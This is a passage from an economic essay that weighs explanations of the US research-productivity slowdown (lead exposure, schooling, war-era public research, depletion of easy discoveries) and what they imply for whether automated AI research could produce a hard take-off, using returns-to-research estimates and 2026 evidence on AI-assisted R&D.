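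A more careful version of the argument is that the war delayed American progress without destroying anything, leaving a stock of unused inventions. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008) offers some support, finding that TFP outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. Field's 2003 paper gives growth rates of 1.29% a year for the war and its aftermath, compared with 2.31% from 1929 to 1941.

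That shortfall adds up to about 7% over seven years. If American firms had made up all of it between 1948 and 1973, TFP growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points a year higher, which is more than a fifth of the later slowdown. A recovery should be fastest at the beginning, when firms have the most unused inventions to adopt, but Bakker and colleagues find that TFP grew faster from 1960 to 1973 than from 1948 to 1960. If the backlog ran out by 1960, its end can't explain a slowdown that began more than a decade later.

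Growth since 1970 looks fairly ordinary over a long enough period, since Gordon estimates that American TFP grew by only 0.46% a year from 1890 to 1920. But in his figures the fast growth began in the 1920s, long before the Second World War, so postwar reconstruction didn't cause it.

### How much the wars could explain

Slower growth in public research could explain about a quarter, and possibly a third, of the American slowdown. Lost scientists and delayed inventions probably add very little, because their effects should have been largest in the 1950s.

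Even that quarter is only partly due to the world wars. The Second World War led the American government to pay universities and companies for research, and several agencies that later funded research took over wartime contracts. But Congress expanded civilian research most in response to the Soviet Union, especially after Sputnik. Without the Cold War, public research might have shrunk in the 1940s instead of the 1970s.

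The explanation also applies mostly to the United States. Japan and West Germany did little military research after 1945, so they had no comparable boom that could end. A drop in American discoveries would eventually have affected them too, because they used American technology, but probably with an extra delay.

The rise and fall of public research has little effect on the estimate that β is about 3.4, because that estimate compares the 1930s with the 2000s. Public research, the type that seems to help productivity most, was a small share of all research in the 1930s. Its share grew enormously and then shrank, but was still larger in the 2000s than in the 1930s.

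The result changes little even on the more extreme assumption that research went from the average postwar mix to entirely private. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimate an average return of 67% on all American research since the war, and Fieldhouse and Mertens combine that figure with their own results to get 56% for private research. The shift to private research would therefore have lowered the average return by about 16%. Treating that as an equal fall in researchers' effectiveness would lower β only from 3.4 to about 3.2.

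## How the cause changes what the slowdown says about hard take-off

The slowdown in human research is evidence against a hard take-off only if its cause would also slow AI research. If discoveries have become harder to make, that would probably slow AI research at least to some extent, but childhood lead poisoning wouldn't. The idea production function gives a rough measure of how much the cause matters.

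### When progress feeds on itself

Better technology doesn't automatically produce more human researchers, but it might produce more AI ones. If AI does all the research, and if effective research input, S, grows in proportion to technology, A, then the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition and give two reasons why S might keep pace with A. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If it becomes more capable instead, each AI researcher may get more done, although Chan and colleagues admit that it's questionable to assume the gain is exactly proportional.

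Each doubling of technology takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β taken from | β | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Made-up borderline case | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 5 years | 28 years | 147 years |

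With the β for chips, the doublings get shorter so quickly that technology would become infinite about 16 months after the first doubling. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues point out that these formulas break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. But progress could still become very fast before reaching those limits. With the β for the economy, progress almost stops after a few doublings.

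The low r for the economy doesn't depend much on how often researchers duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two estimates of β based on the figures of Bloom and colleagues, 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Either way, r is about 0.3. This is because r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input when technology grows at a steady rate, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. One can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β separately.

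Chips have had an r of about 5 for decades without an explosion because people did most of the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip didn't double the number of engineers.

The assumption that S grows in proportion to A is much less natural when A is TFP. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while American TFP rose by about a third. The capacity to run AI researchers could similarly grow much faster than TFP. If that capacity grows by η% for every 1% rise in A, the condition for acceleration becomes λη > β. With λ at 1 and η at 4, progress would accelerate even if β were 3.4. The economy's β is therefore weaker evidence against a take-off than it first appears.

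A shortage of computers would work in the opposite direction. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking, and better software doesn't create more of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what happens if the supply of computers for experiments is fixed:

- If extra AI researchers can easily make up for missing computers, the condition is still that β is below λ.
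- If computers always account for a fixed share of research costs, β has to be below λ multiplied by the remaining share. With λ at 1 and computers at half of costs, β has to be below 0.5.
- If researchers are a poor substitute for computers, β has to be negative, which means that discoveries would have to get easier as technology advanced. The paper calls this fairly implausible.

### How damaged researchers would distort β

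If economists don't notice that researchers have become less effective, their estimates of β will be too high.

Suppose that λ is 1, and that over several decades growth halves, the number of researchers quadruples and technology rises by half. These are round numbers, but they roughly resemble the American record since about 1970. If discoveries had got no harder and researchers no worse, growth would have quadrupled. It halved instead, so research productivity fell to one eighth. If harder discoveries caused the whole fall, then 1.5^β = 8, and

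β = ln 8 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 5.1

If each researcher also became 20% less effective, four times as many researchers would do only 3.2 times as much work. Harder discoveries would then have to account for a 6.4-fold fall instead of an 8-fold one, which would lower β to about 4.6.

β would be as low as 1 only if discoveries had become just 1.5 times as hard. The rest of the 8-fold fall would have to come from worse researchers, each about 81% less effective than before.

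| Fall in each researcher's effectiveness | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 76% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 81% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 50% row is the most important because a 50% fall in effectiveness halves growth, which is enough to explain the whole slowdown in this example. Yet β is still 3.4, because the number of researchers quadrupled and growth didn't. Most of the evidence that discoveries got harder comes from the extra researchers rather than from the slowdown. Even if lead had caused all of the slowdown, r would still be far below 1.

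The same is true of the real figures. American research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for only about a factor of two, and the increase in research input accounts for the remaining factor of about 20. Without the slowdown, β would still be about 2.8.

Even on generous estimates, lead, schooling and war together would have made researchers 52% less effective, not 81%. The estimates are 24% for lead, 25% for the weaker cohorts born after 1947, and 16% for the shift from public to private research. Since the effects multiply, researchers would keep 0.76 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 48%, of their effectiveness. Even the 52% fall is probably too high, because lead may be one of the reasons the later cohorts were weaker.

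The total fall comes close to 81% only if it includes the fall in average ability as research expanded, which Ekerdt and Wu estimate at 49%. The total is then 76%, which leaves β at about 1.7 in the illustrative case and about 2.1 in the longer American record. Progress wouldn't accelerate in either case if S grew only in proportion to A.

Lead, schooling and war together made researchers more than 81% less effective only if lead did far more harm than seems likely. If lead alone made them 75% less effective, instead of 24%, the combined loss would be 84% and β would be about 0.6. But for lead to do that much harm, a researcher's output would have to depend extremely steeply on ability.

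One can argue more strongly that r is near 1 by disputing how economists measure research. Bloom and colleagues use research spending, adjusted for wages. Ekerdt and Wu count researchers, whose number grew by about 2.6% a year from 1960 to 2017. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, that implies a β of 1.72. Correcting for the fall in researchers' average ability lowers β to 0.93, which puts r slightly above 1 if λ is 1.

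That result is fragile, though. American TFP grew by closer to 1.2% a year over those decades, which would raise the corrected β to about 1.2 and lower r to just under 0.9. A count of people also leaves out laboratories and computers, which researchers now use much more. The r for the economy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to about 1, depending mostly on how one measures research.

### If discoveries got harder

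Depletion is the explanation that counts most against a hard take-off. If people have already made the easy discoveries, an AI has to start with the hard ones, however clever it is. How much this matters depends on whether the economy's β also applies to AI research, a field people have worked in for a much shorter time.

A large β stops progress from accelerating by itself, but progress can still become much faster for a while. If research input grows quickly for some other reason, such as companies buying more computers, technology grows about r times as fast as the input does.

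*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this to estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of ordinary technological progress into ten years. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, it would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. For example, effort could jump 21.5-fold at the start, making progress ten times as fast, and then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as discoveries get harder.

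In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the human total. Technology would then become about 50 times as advanced, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. People alone could never progress this fast, because human research effort grows by only about 4% a year.

That forecast assumes thinking can replace laboratory work, or at least make up for a shortage of it. The paper also includes a more pessimistic formula, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. With that formula, ten million times as much research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries don't get harder.

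So depletion is compatible with a decade of very fast progress, but it is much harder to reconcile with a hard take-off, which has to happen within days or months. A company can't build many new computer factories in that time, so most of the improvement has to come from software, and each improvement has to help produce the next.

### If researchers had too much to learn

The burden of knowledge should matter much less for AI than for people, because companies can pay to train an AI once and then copy it as many times as their computers allow.

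Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run enough copies to match about 20 million researchers. Those computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, so the estimate treats 500,000 tokens as roughly one researcher's working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

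An AI can also train for much longer than a person lives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines an AI spending the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is five years old. An AI could become an expert in many fields, instead of having to specialise and find colleagues who know the rest.

If the burden of knowledge fully explained the fall in research productivity, we could infer very little about AI from that fall. But the burden seems to explain only a small part of it. Removing the 30% loss that Benjamin Jones attributes to researchers starting later would lower the economy's β from 3.4 to about 3.1. Narrower expertise must have reduced productivity further, but that loss would have to be enormous for removing it to bring β anywhere near 1.

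### If researchers became less able

Lead exposure, bad schools and the recruitment of less able researchers wouldn't affect AI directly. A country that doubles its number of scientists usually has to accept weaker applicants, but a company can double its AI workforce by running more copies of its best model.

This affects λ as well as β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some of the apparent duplication of work among human researchers may instead come from each new group being less able than the last. Ekerdt and Wu's results suggest that falling ability accounts for about half of the apparent duplication. If so, λ would be closer to 1 for AI, and progress would respond more strongly to extra AI researchers than to extra human ones.

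If lead exposure slowed progress a lot by lowering people's IQs a few points, then raising intelligence by a few points should speed it up a lot, and an AI somewhat cleverer than the best scientists would be enormously more productive. The slowdown would then be evidence for a hard take-off.

Suppose a loss of 4 IQ points caused the entire slowdown by cutting research output by two-thirds. Each gain of 4 points would then triple output, and a gain of 15 points would multiply it about 60-fold. If returns to intelligence were that steep, the first AI modestly smarter than the best human researchers could produce more research than all of them together.

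The returns to intelligence are very unlikely to be that steep. If they were, the rise of about 17 points in American IQ scores between 1932 and 1989 should have made each researcher about a hundred times as productive, and nothing like that happened. The rise in scores may not have reflected a real improvement in the abilities that research needs, but in that case a small fall in scores is also doubtful evidence about those abilities.

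A milder version of the argument is more plausible. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, more capable AI would increase effective research input by more than a count of researchers implies, and S would grow faster than A.

Yudkowsky also argues that people have invented agriculture, science and computers but have never been able to use them to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could improve the equivalent of its own brain. He argues that brains didn't become exponentially harder for evolution to improve, because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it.

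Lead poisoning is one of the few things that changed the brains of whole generations, though for the worse. If lead had clearly slowed invention, we would have some direct evidence about how much research depends on intelligence, but nobody has yet measured its effect on invention. Some of the harm also seems to have affected perseverance more than intelligence, and a more persevering AI might not be more brilliant.

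### If war research had sped things up

If progress was fast in the 1950s and 1960s because governments paid for so much research, and slowed when they cut back, then the slowdown mostly reflects funding cuts. It implies that progress responds to money and organisation, but doesn't show how much harder discoveries get.

Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. If the war explanation is right, this spending should produce fast progress in AI for as long as it lasts.

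This supports rapid progress more than a hard take-off. A boom that depends on spending can end when investors or governments stop paying. Spending also takes time to raise productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that public research took 8 to 15 years to have a clear effect. An AI company can use a better model in its own laboratory much sooner than that, but the rest of the economy may not respond any faster than it did after Sputnik.

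Part of the benefit of wartime and Cold War research also came from sharing it. Companies racing each other to build better AI have good reasons to keep their methods secret, so several of them may pay for the same discovery, which would lower λ.

### If population growth had stopped the acceleration

Scott Alexander offers a different explanation in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He argues that economic growth accelerated for thousands of years towards a singularity, here meaning the point at which a growth formula reaches infinity. In his view, the acceleration stopped around 1960 because population growth stopped accelerating.

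He starts with a 1960 paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster. In von Foerster's model, each person has some chance of making a useful discovery. Discoveries let the land feed more people, and more people make more discoveries, so each generation is larger than the last and grows faster.

In Alexander's simplified example, the world has 100 million people in the year 1, and the population takes 1,000 years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so there are 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The population reaches infinity before 2000. Von Foerster's equation, which he fitted to real data, reached infinity in 2026. He gave the date as Friday 13 November, partly as a joke.

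The world left that path almost as soon as he published. People had become rich enough to raise more children than before, but they chose to have fewer. Extra money, which had previously led to more food, more people and eventually more inventors, now mostly bought machines such as tractors, which Alexander points out can't invent things.

If money can buy AI researchers, economic growth will once again produce more minds to make discoveries. Alexander thinks this could restart the old acceleration even if AI isn't much smarter than people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor".

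Von Foerster's model applies the acceleration condition to people. If population rose in proportion to technology, then S did too, and growth could accelerate only if r was above 1. So if Alexander is right about the past, human research had an r above 1 for most of history. That is hard to reconcile with an r of 0.3 since the 1930s, unless the rate at which discoveries get harder to make has recently increased, or population used to grow by more than technology did.

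The evidence for the long acceleration is poor, however. Estimates of world output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork. One reader of the essay objected that Alexander's graph measures time as years before 2020, which exaggerates the break around 1960. When the reader used 2050 or 2100 as the reference date, a straight line fitted the recent points much better. The reader also complained that Alexander had left out some periods, including those when output fell. Alexander replied by pointing to a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which shows the same pattern but uses the size of the economy instead of the date, so it doesn't depend on a reference year.

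Population also can't explain why growth suddenly fell in 1973. Slower population growth would stop progress from accelerating, or slow it gradually, and the number of researchers in rich countries kept rising anyway because a growing share of people went into research. Alexander acknowledges this rise, and also that discoveries got harder. His explanation accounts much better for why growth stopped accelerating after 1960 than for the sudden fall.

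Having more AI workers doesn't guarantee a take-off either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which the cost of running AI falls quickly, but AI learns to do new kinds of research task too slowly. Companies could then run enormous numbers of AI researchers, but research would be limited by how fast people could finish the tasks that AI couldn't do. Growth would level off or fall towards zero, depending on how far capability lagged behind.

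In the opposite case, machines can do all work, including building more machines. The stock of machines could then grow at a rate proportional to A, and technology would eventually grow at about r times that rate. Both growth rates would rise as technology improved, even if r were only 0.3. In theory, depletion can't prevent acceleration in a fully automated economy until it runs short of land, energy or materials. But this would be an industrial explosion, and factories take months or years to build, so it would probably look like a soft take-off at first.

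### How much should the slowdown change one's mind?

A simple probability calculation shows why it matters whether something other than discoveries getting harder could have caused the slowdown. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that AI would take off quickly once it could improve AI. You also think a slowdown like the one since 1973 had a 30% chance of happening if AI would take off quickly, and a 60% chance if it wouldn't. The second chance is higher because discoveries getting much harder would both slow progress and weaken a take-off.

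Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Hard take-off is true in 400 of them, and 30% of those, or 120, have a slowdown. It's false in the other 600, and 60% of those, or 360, have one. We live in a world with a slowdown, so the chance that hard take-off is true is 120 out of 480, or 25%.

Now suppose an independent cause, such as lead, also had an 80% chance of producing the slowdown by itself. Of the 280 take-off worlds that would have avoided a slowdown, 224 now have one, bringing the number of take-off worlds with a slowdown to 344. Of the 240 other worlds that would have avoided one, 192 now have one, bringing their number to 552. Hard take-off is true in 344 of the 896 worlds with a slowdown, so the chance that it is true is about 38%.

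The slowdown is now almost useless as evidence, because it would probably have happened either way. But 80% is far too high for any cause we have good evidence for, except depletion.

| Chance that the independent cause would produce the slowdown by itself | Chance of hard take-off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 40% |

Lead and poor schooling each seem able to explain only a small part of the slowdown, and the fall in public research could explain perhaps a quarter. The chance that one of them would have caused the whole slowdown is probably closer to 10% than to 80%. On these numbers, the probability of a hard take-off rises only from 25% to 28%.

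The 30% and 60% are invented, and the result depends on them more than on anything else. If you think a slowdown was almost as likely with hard take-off as without it, perhaps because AI software has little in common with plumbing and jet engines, then the slowdown was never strong evidence about AI. The 40% also has to be estimated without considering the slowdown, or you would be counting the same evidence twice.

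Several causes may each have contributed part of the slowdown, but the calculation also assumes that it either happened or didn't. The calculation leaves out the other evidence that discoveries get harder. Someone who attributes the slowdown to lead still has to explain why progress needed more researchers.

Finally, the independent cause has to be equally likely to produce a slowdown whether or not hard take-off is true. Lead probably doesn't meet this condition, because it would have damaged progress much more if research depended steeply on intelligence, which would also make a hard take-off more likely. Suppose lead had an 80% chance of causing the slowdown if hard take-off is true, but only a 20% chance if it's false. The slowdown would then happen in 344 of the take-off worlds and 408 of the others, and the probability of a hard take-off would rise from 40% to about 46%.

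## Whether the record of human research is a guide to AI research

Even if depletion caused most of the slowdown, it may affect AI research differently. The American economy's returns ratio, r, of about 0.3 reflects research on everything from seeds to jet engines, very little of which resembles writing better AI software. Direct estimates of r for AI software are closer to 1, though with a wide margin of error.

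### Thorstad's case that AI will run into depletion

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that depletion applies to machines as well as people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI can come close to human intelligence, but disputes the hypothesis that self-improvement will then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

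He starts with the burden of proof. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts growth like that needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect something slower:

- Discoveries get harder. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.
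- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast.
- Physics sets limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them.
- Ability grows more slowly than computing power. Computers have become exponentially more powerful, but their performance at chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding has improved only linearly.

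Thorstad thinks the depletion of easy discoveries would hold back AI as well as human researchers, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so machines would be left with the hard ones too. He accepts that AI would escape the burden of knowledge, since machines are good at storing what others have learned. He also allows that depletion might not stop AI from getting somewhat beyond present knowledge. It would matter more over many rounds of self-improvement, because even a small loss in each round compounds.

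Thorstad also asserts that researchers in drugs and farming didn't get lazier or worse educated. The evidence on lead, schooling and war mostly supports him, since none of them could cause a fortyfold fall. But regulators demand much larger trials than in the 1950s, so the drug figures reflect regulation as well as depletion.

His use of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is less convincing. He cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for chips. But chips still have an r of about 5, because they improved by much more than 18-fold. Falling research productivity would prevent a take-off only if it fell faster than research input rose.

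Thorstad's point about linear gains has a similar weakness. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He is surely right, but a take-off doesn't require intelligence to grow as fast as transistor counts. Better chips can also run more copies of an AI, and those copies add to research input even if none is smarter.

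How fast progress appears also depends on how it is measured. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether that counts as slow depends on what the ability is for, and nobody has a rating scale for AI research that settles the question.

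Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that his opponents have shown little. David Chalmers offers one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, to support the claim that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when nearly all the easy discoveries were still available, so his success can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements.

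### Slower growth in the world economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks people who expect explosive growth have neglected the slowdown. Annual growth in world output fell from more than 5% in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even though the economy doubled roughly three times over that period. By his reading of the historical estimates, three doublings had always brought faster growth before, apart from rare fluctuations. He suggests that growth may already have passed its all-time peak.

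Vinding also points to computers, which for decades have been far better than people at arithmetic and at storing information. Scientists use them constantly, yet growth has declined. If human thinking were the main limit on progress, growth should have risen as machines took over more of the thinking. He infers that thinking is one bottleneck among many, along with energy, materials and manufacturing. He regards each of his observations as weak evidence, but thinks that together they give good reason for scepticism.

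In a forum exchange with Vinding, a defender of the explosive growth prediction replied that the growth models behind it already assume that discoveries get harder. That is a fairly good answer to the charge that the prediction neglects this. Growth in world output is also a worse measure of discovery than growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because output growth falls when population growth slows or poor countries finish catching up.

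Thorstad's own point about bottlenecks weakens the argument about computers. If machines do half the work of research instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes twice as fast. If machines do 90% of it, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so we would expect calculators and databases to have brought modest benefits for decades whether or not complete automation would be explosive.

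### Fixed brains and new curves

Yudkowsky thinks the record of human research is a bad guide to minds that can improve themselves, because people have never been able to improve their own brains. That record shows only how much a fixed kind of mind achieves as its knowledge and tools get better.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human engineers do the work. If the engineers ran on the computers they were improving, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe that figure, but he thinks it would be strange if faster engineers didn't bring faster progress. He adds that if the difficulty of improving chips had risen steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers shouldn't have been able to improve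 them exponentially either.

He treats the number of engineers as constant, but research input rose 18-fold. Chips improved by far more than that, so correcting for the increase changes little. The correction matters much more for the whole economy, where research input grew more than 20-fold while technology improved only a few-fold. His argument therefore supports acceleration in chips, but not in research generally.

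Yudkowsky also thinks human groups are a poor model for groups of AIs. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played an online chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. He was reading their discussion forum during the game, which Yudkowsky admits weakens the example. Unlike the players, AIs could copy the skill of the best among them into all the others.

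If he is right, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when research input rises, would be higher for AIs than for people. He blames bureaucracy for science's poor record, but concedes that more generous explanations would also apply to AIs. Problems may have become harder, or each important discovery may have to wait for the one before it.

Gwern Branwen, who compiled *Scientific stagnation*, accepts more of the case for depletion than Yudkowsky does. He finds it plausible that technologies follow S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. But he suggests that AI might be "an entirely new S-curve of its own", because a genius today is clever in much the same way as one 1,500 years ago. If so, AI research could be near the bottom of its curve while human research is near the top of its own, and a take-off could happen even if depletion is real.

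This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the curve for human research, but it isn't evidence that the curve for AI research is steep or will rise far before it levels off. Finding that out requires measuring AI research itself.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when engineers can train an equally capable model with less computing. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700.

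When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1. But estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary a lot, and r varies with them.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year |
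|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All improvements to software | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All improvements to software | 2.1 |

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a study of such estimates in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls it the most detailed study of returns to software research to date. The study concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth in software, but that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

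In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Their estimates, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration. In the same year Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. All of that range is above the economy's 0.3, but part of it is below 1.

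These estimates may be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when companies were also adding computers very quickly. Some of the progress that economists credit to software may have depended on the extra hardware. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

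*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple example of how progress in algorithms could depend on hardware. In the example, a model's ability is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but better algorithms help only up to a level that depends on the amount of computing. While a company keeps buying computers, its algorithms seem to improve steadily. If it stops, further discoveries have no effect because they require more computing than it has.

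Efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which fits this example. But a more hopeful explanation is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large machines because they expected to have more computers every year. With a fixed stock of computers, they might have found different methods.

### Does AI speed up its own improvement?

An r of 1 is at the threshold only if better models make research correspondingly more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether they do, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability.

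Making software about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. With r at 1, each point therefore has to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Anthropic's 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers in 2026, they reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if earlier models had given no help, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is less than the 15% required.

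The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2% to 4% a point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The calculation is sensitive to r, however. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and r is 2.1, each point needs to add only about 7%, and the fourfold gain would be enough. The benefit per point also seems to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So AI research was probably below the threshold in mid-2026 but may rise above it later.

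Other measurements from 2026 show very fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

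Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. The rate was about threefold before 2024, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning and could no longer expand it so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November.

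Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing it. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and leading companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year. If r is about 1, this growth in inputs would produce very fast progress even if the models didn't help with the research. Also, time horizons measure ability rather than efficiency, so one can't infer r directly from them.

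The speed-up may be narrow too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. AI research includes a lot of programming, but it also involves deciding which ideas deserve an expensive test, and that kind of judgement is hard to check quickly.

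There is some evidence that models are getting better at the decisions that arise in AI research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on such decisions, its 2025 models did better about half the time, and a model it tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the rise is large for six months, and it is more direct evidence about AI research than anything in the economic record.

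A share of 26% doesn't by itself imply a large acceleration. If Claude did that share instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would be only about 35% faster. With a share of 90%, it could be ten times as fast. The next few years of this measurement should therefore be much more informative than the first six months.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If thinking took almost no time but the number of computers stayed the same, AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

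How much this would slow them depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computers as relative prices changed. If companies hire many more people when computers become relatively expensive, the two are good substitutes.

The result depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow, which nobody has been able to check. If they do, researchers and computers seem to replace each other fairly easily, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with those models.

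Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could get around a shortage by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, running each test with fewer resources, or looking for improvements that need no tests. Each approach is plausible, but all three are forms of research, so depletion may affect them too.

Even without a shortage, progress could come in spurts. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Cutting the cost of the first process by 90% reduces the total by 45%, but cutting it by 99% reduces the total by only 49.5%. Some parts of the software can also be improved only so far. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed.

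Companies can buy more computers, but that takes time, and opposition to data centres is growing. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The limit on computing power therefore matters much more for a take-off within months than for one that lasts a decade.

This is probably the strongest argument against a hard take-off, and it would be just as strong if TFP had kept growing at its old rate after 1973. It is also easier to test. An AI company could randomly assign different amounts of AI labour and computing to similar teams and compare how much they discover. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

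### Long-open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI often hasn't got stuck on the same problems as people, which suggests that the difficulty of a discovery depends partly on the kind of mind attempting it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

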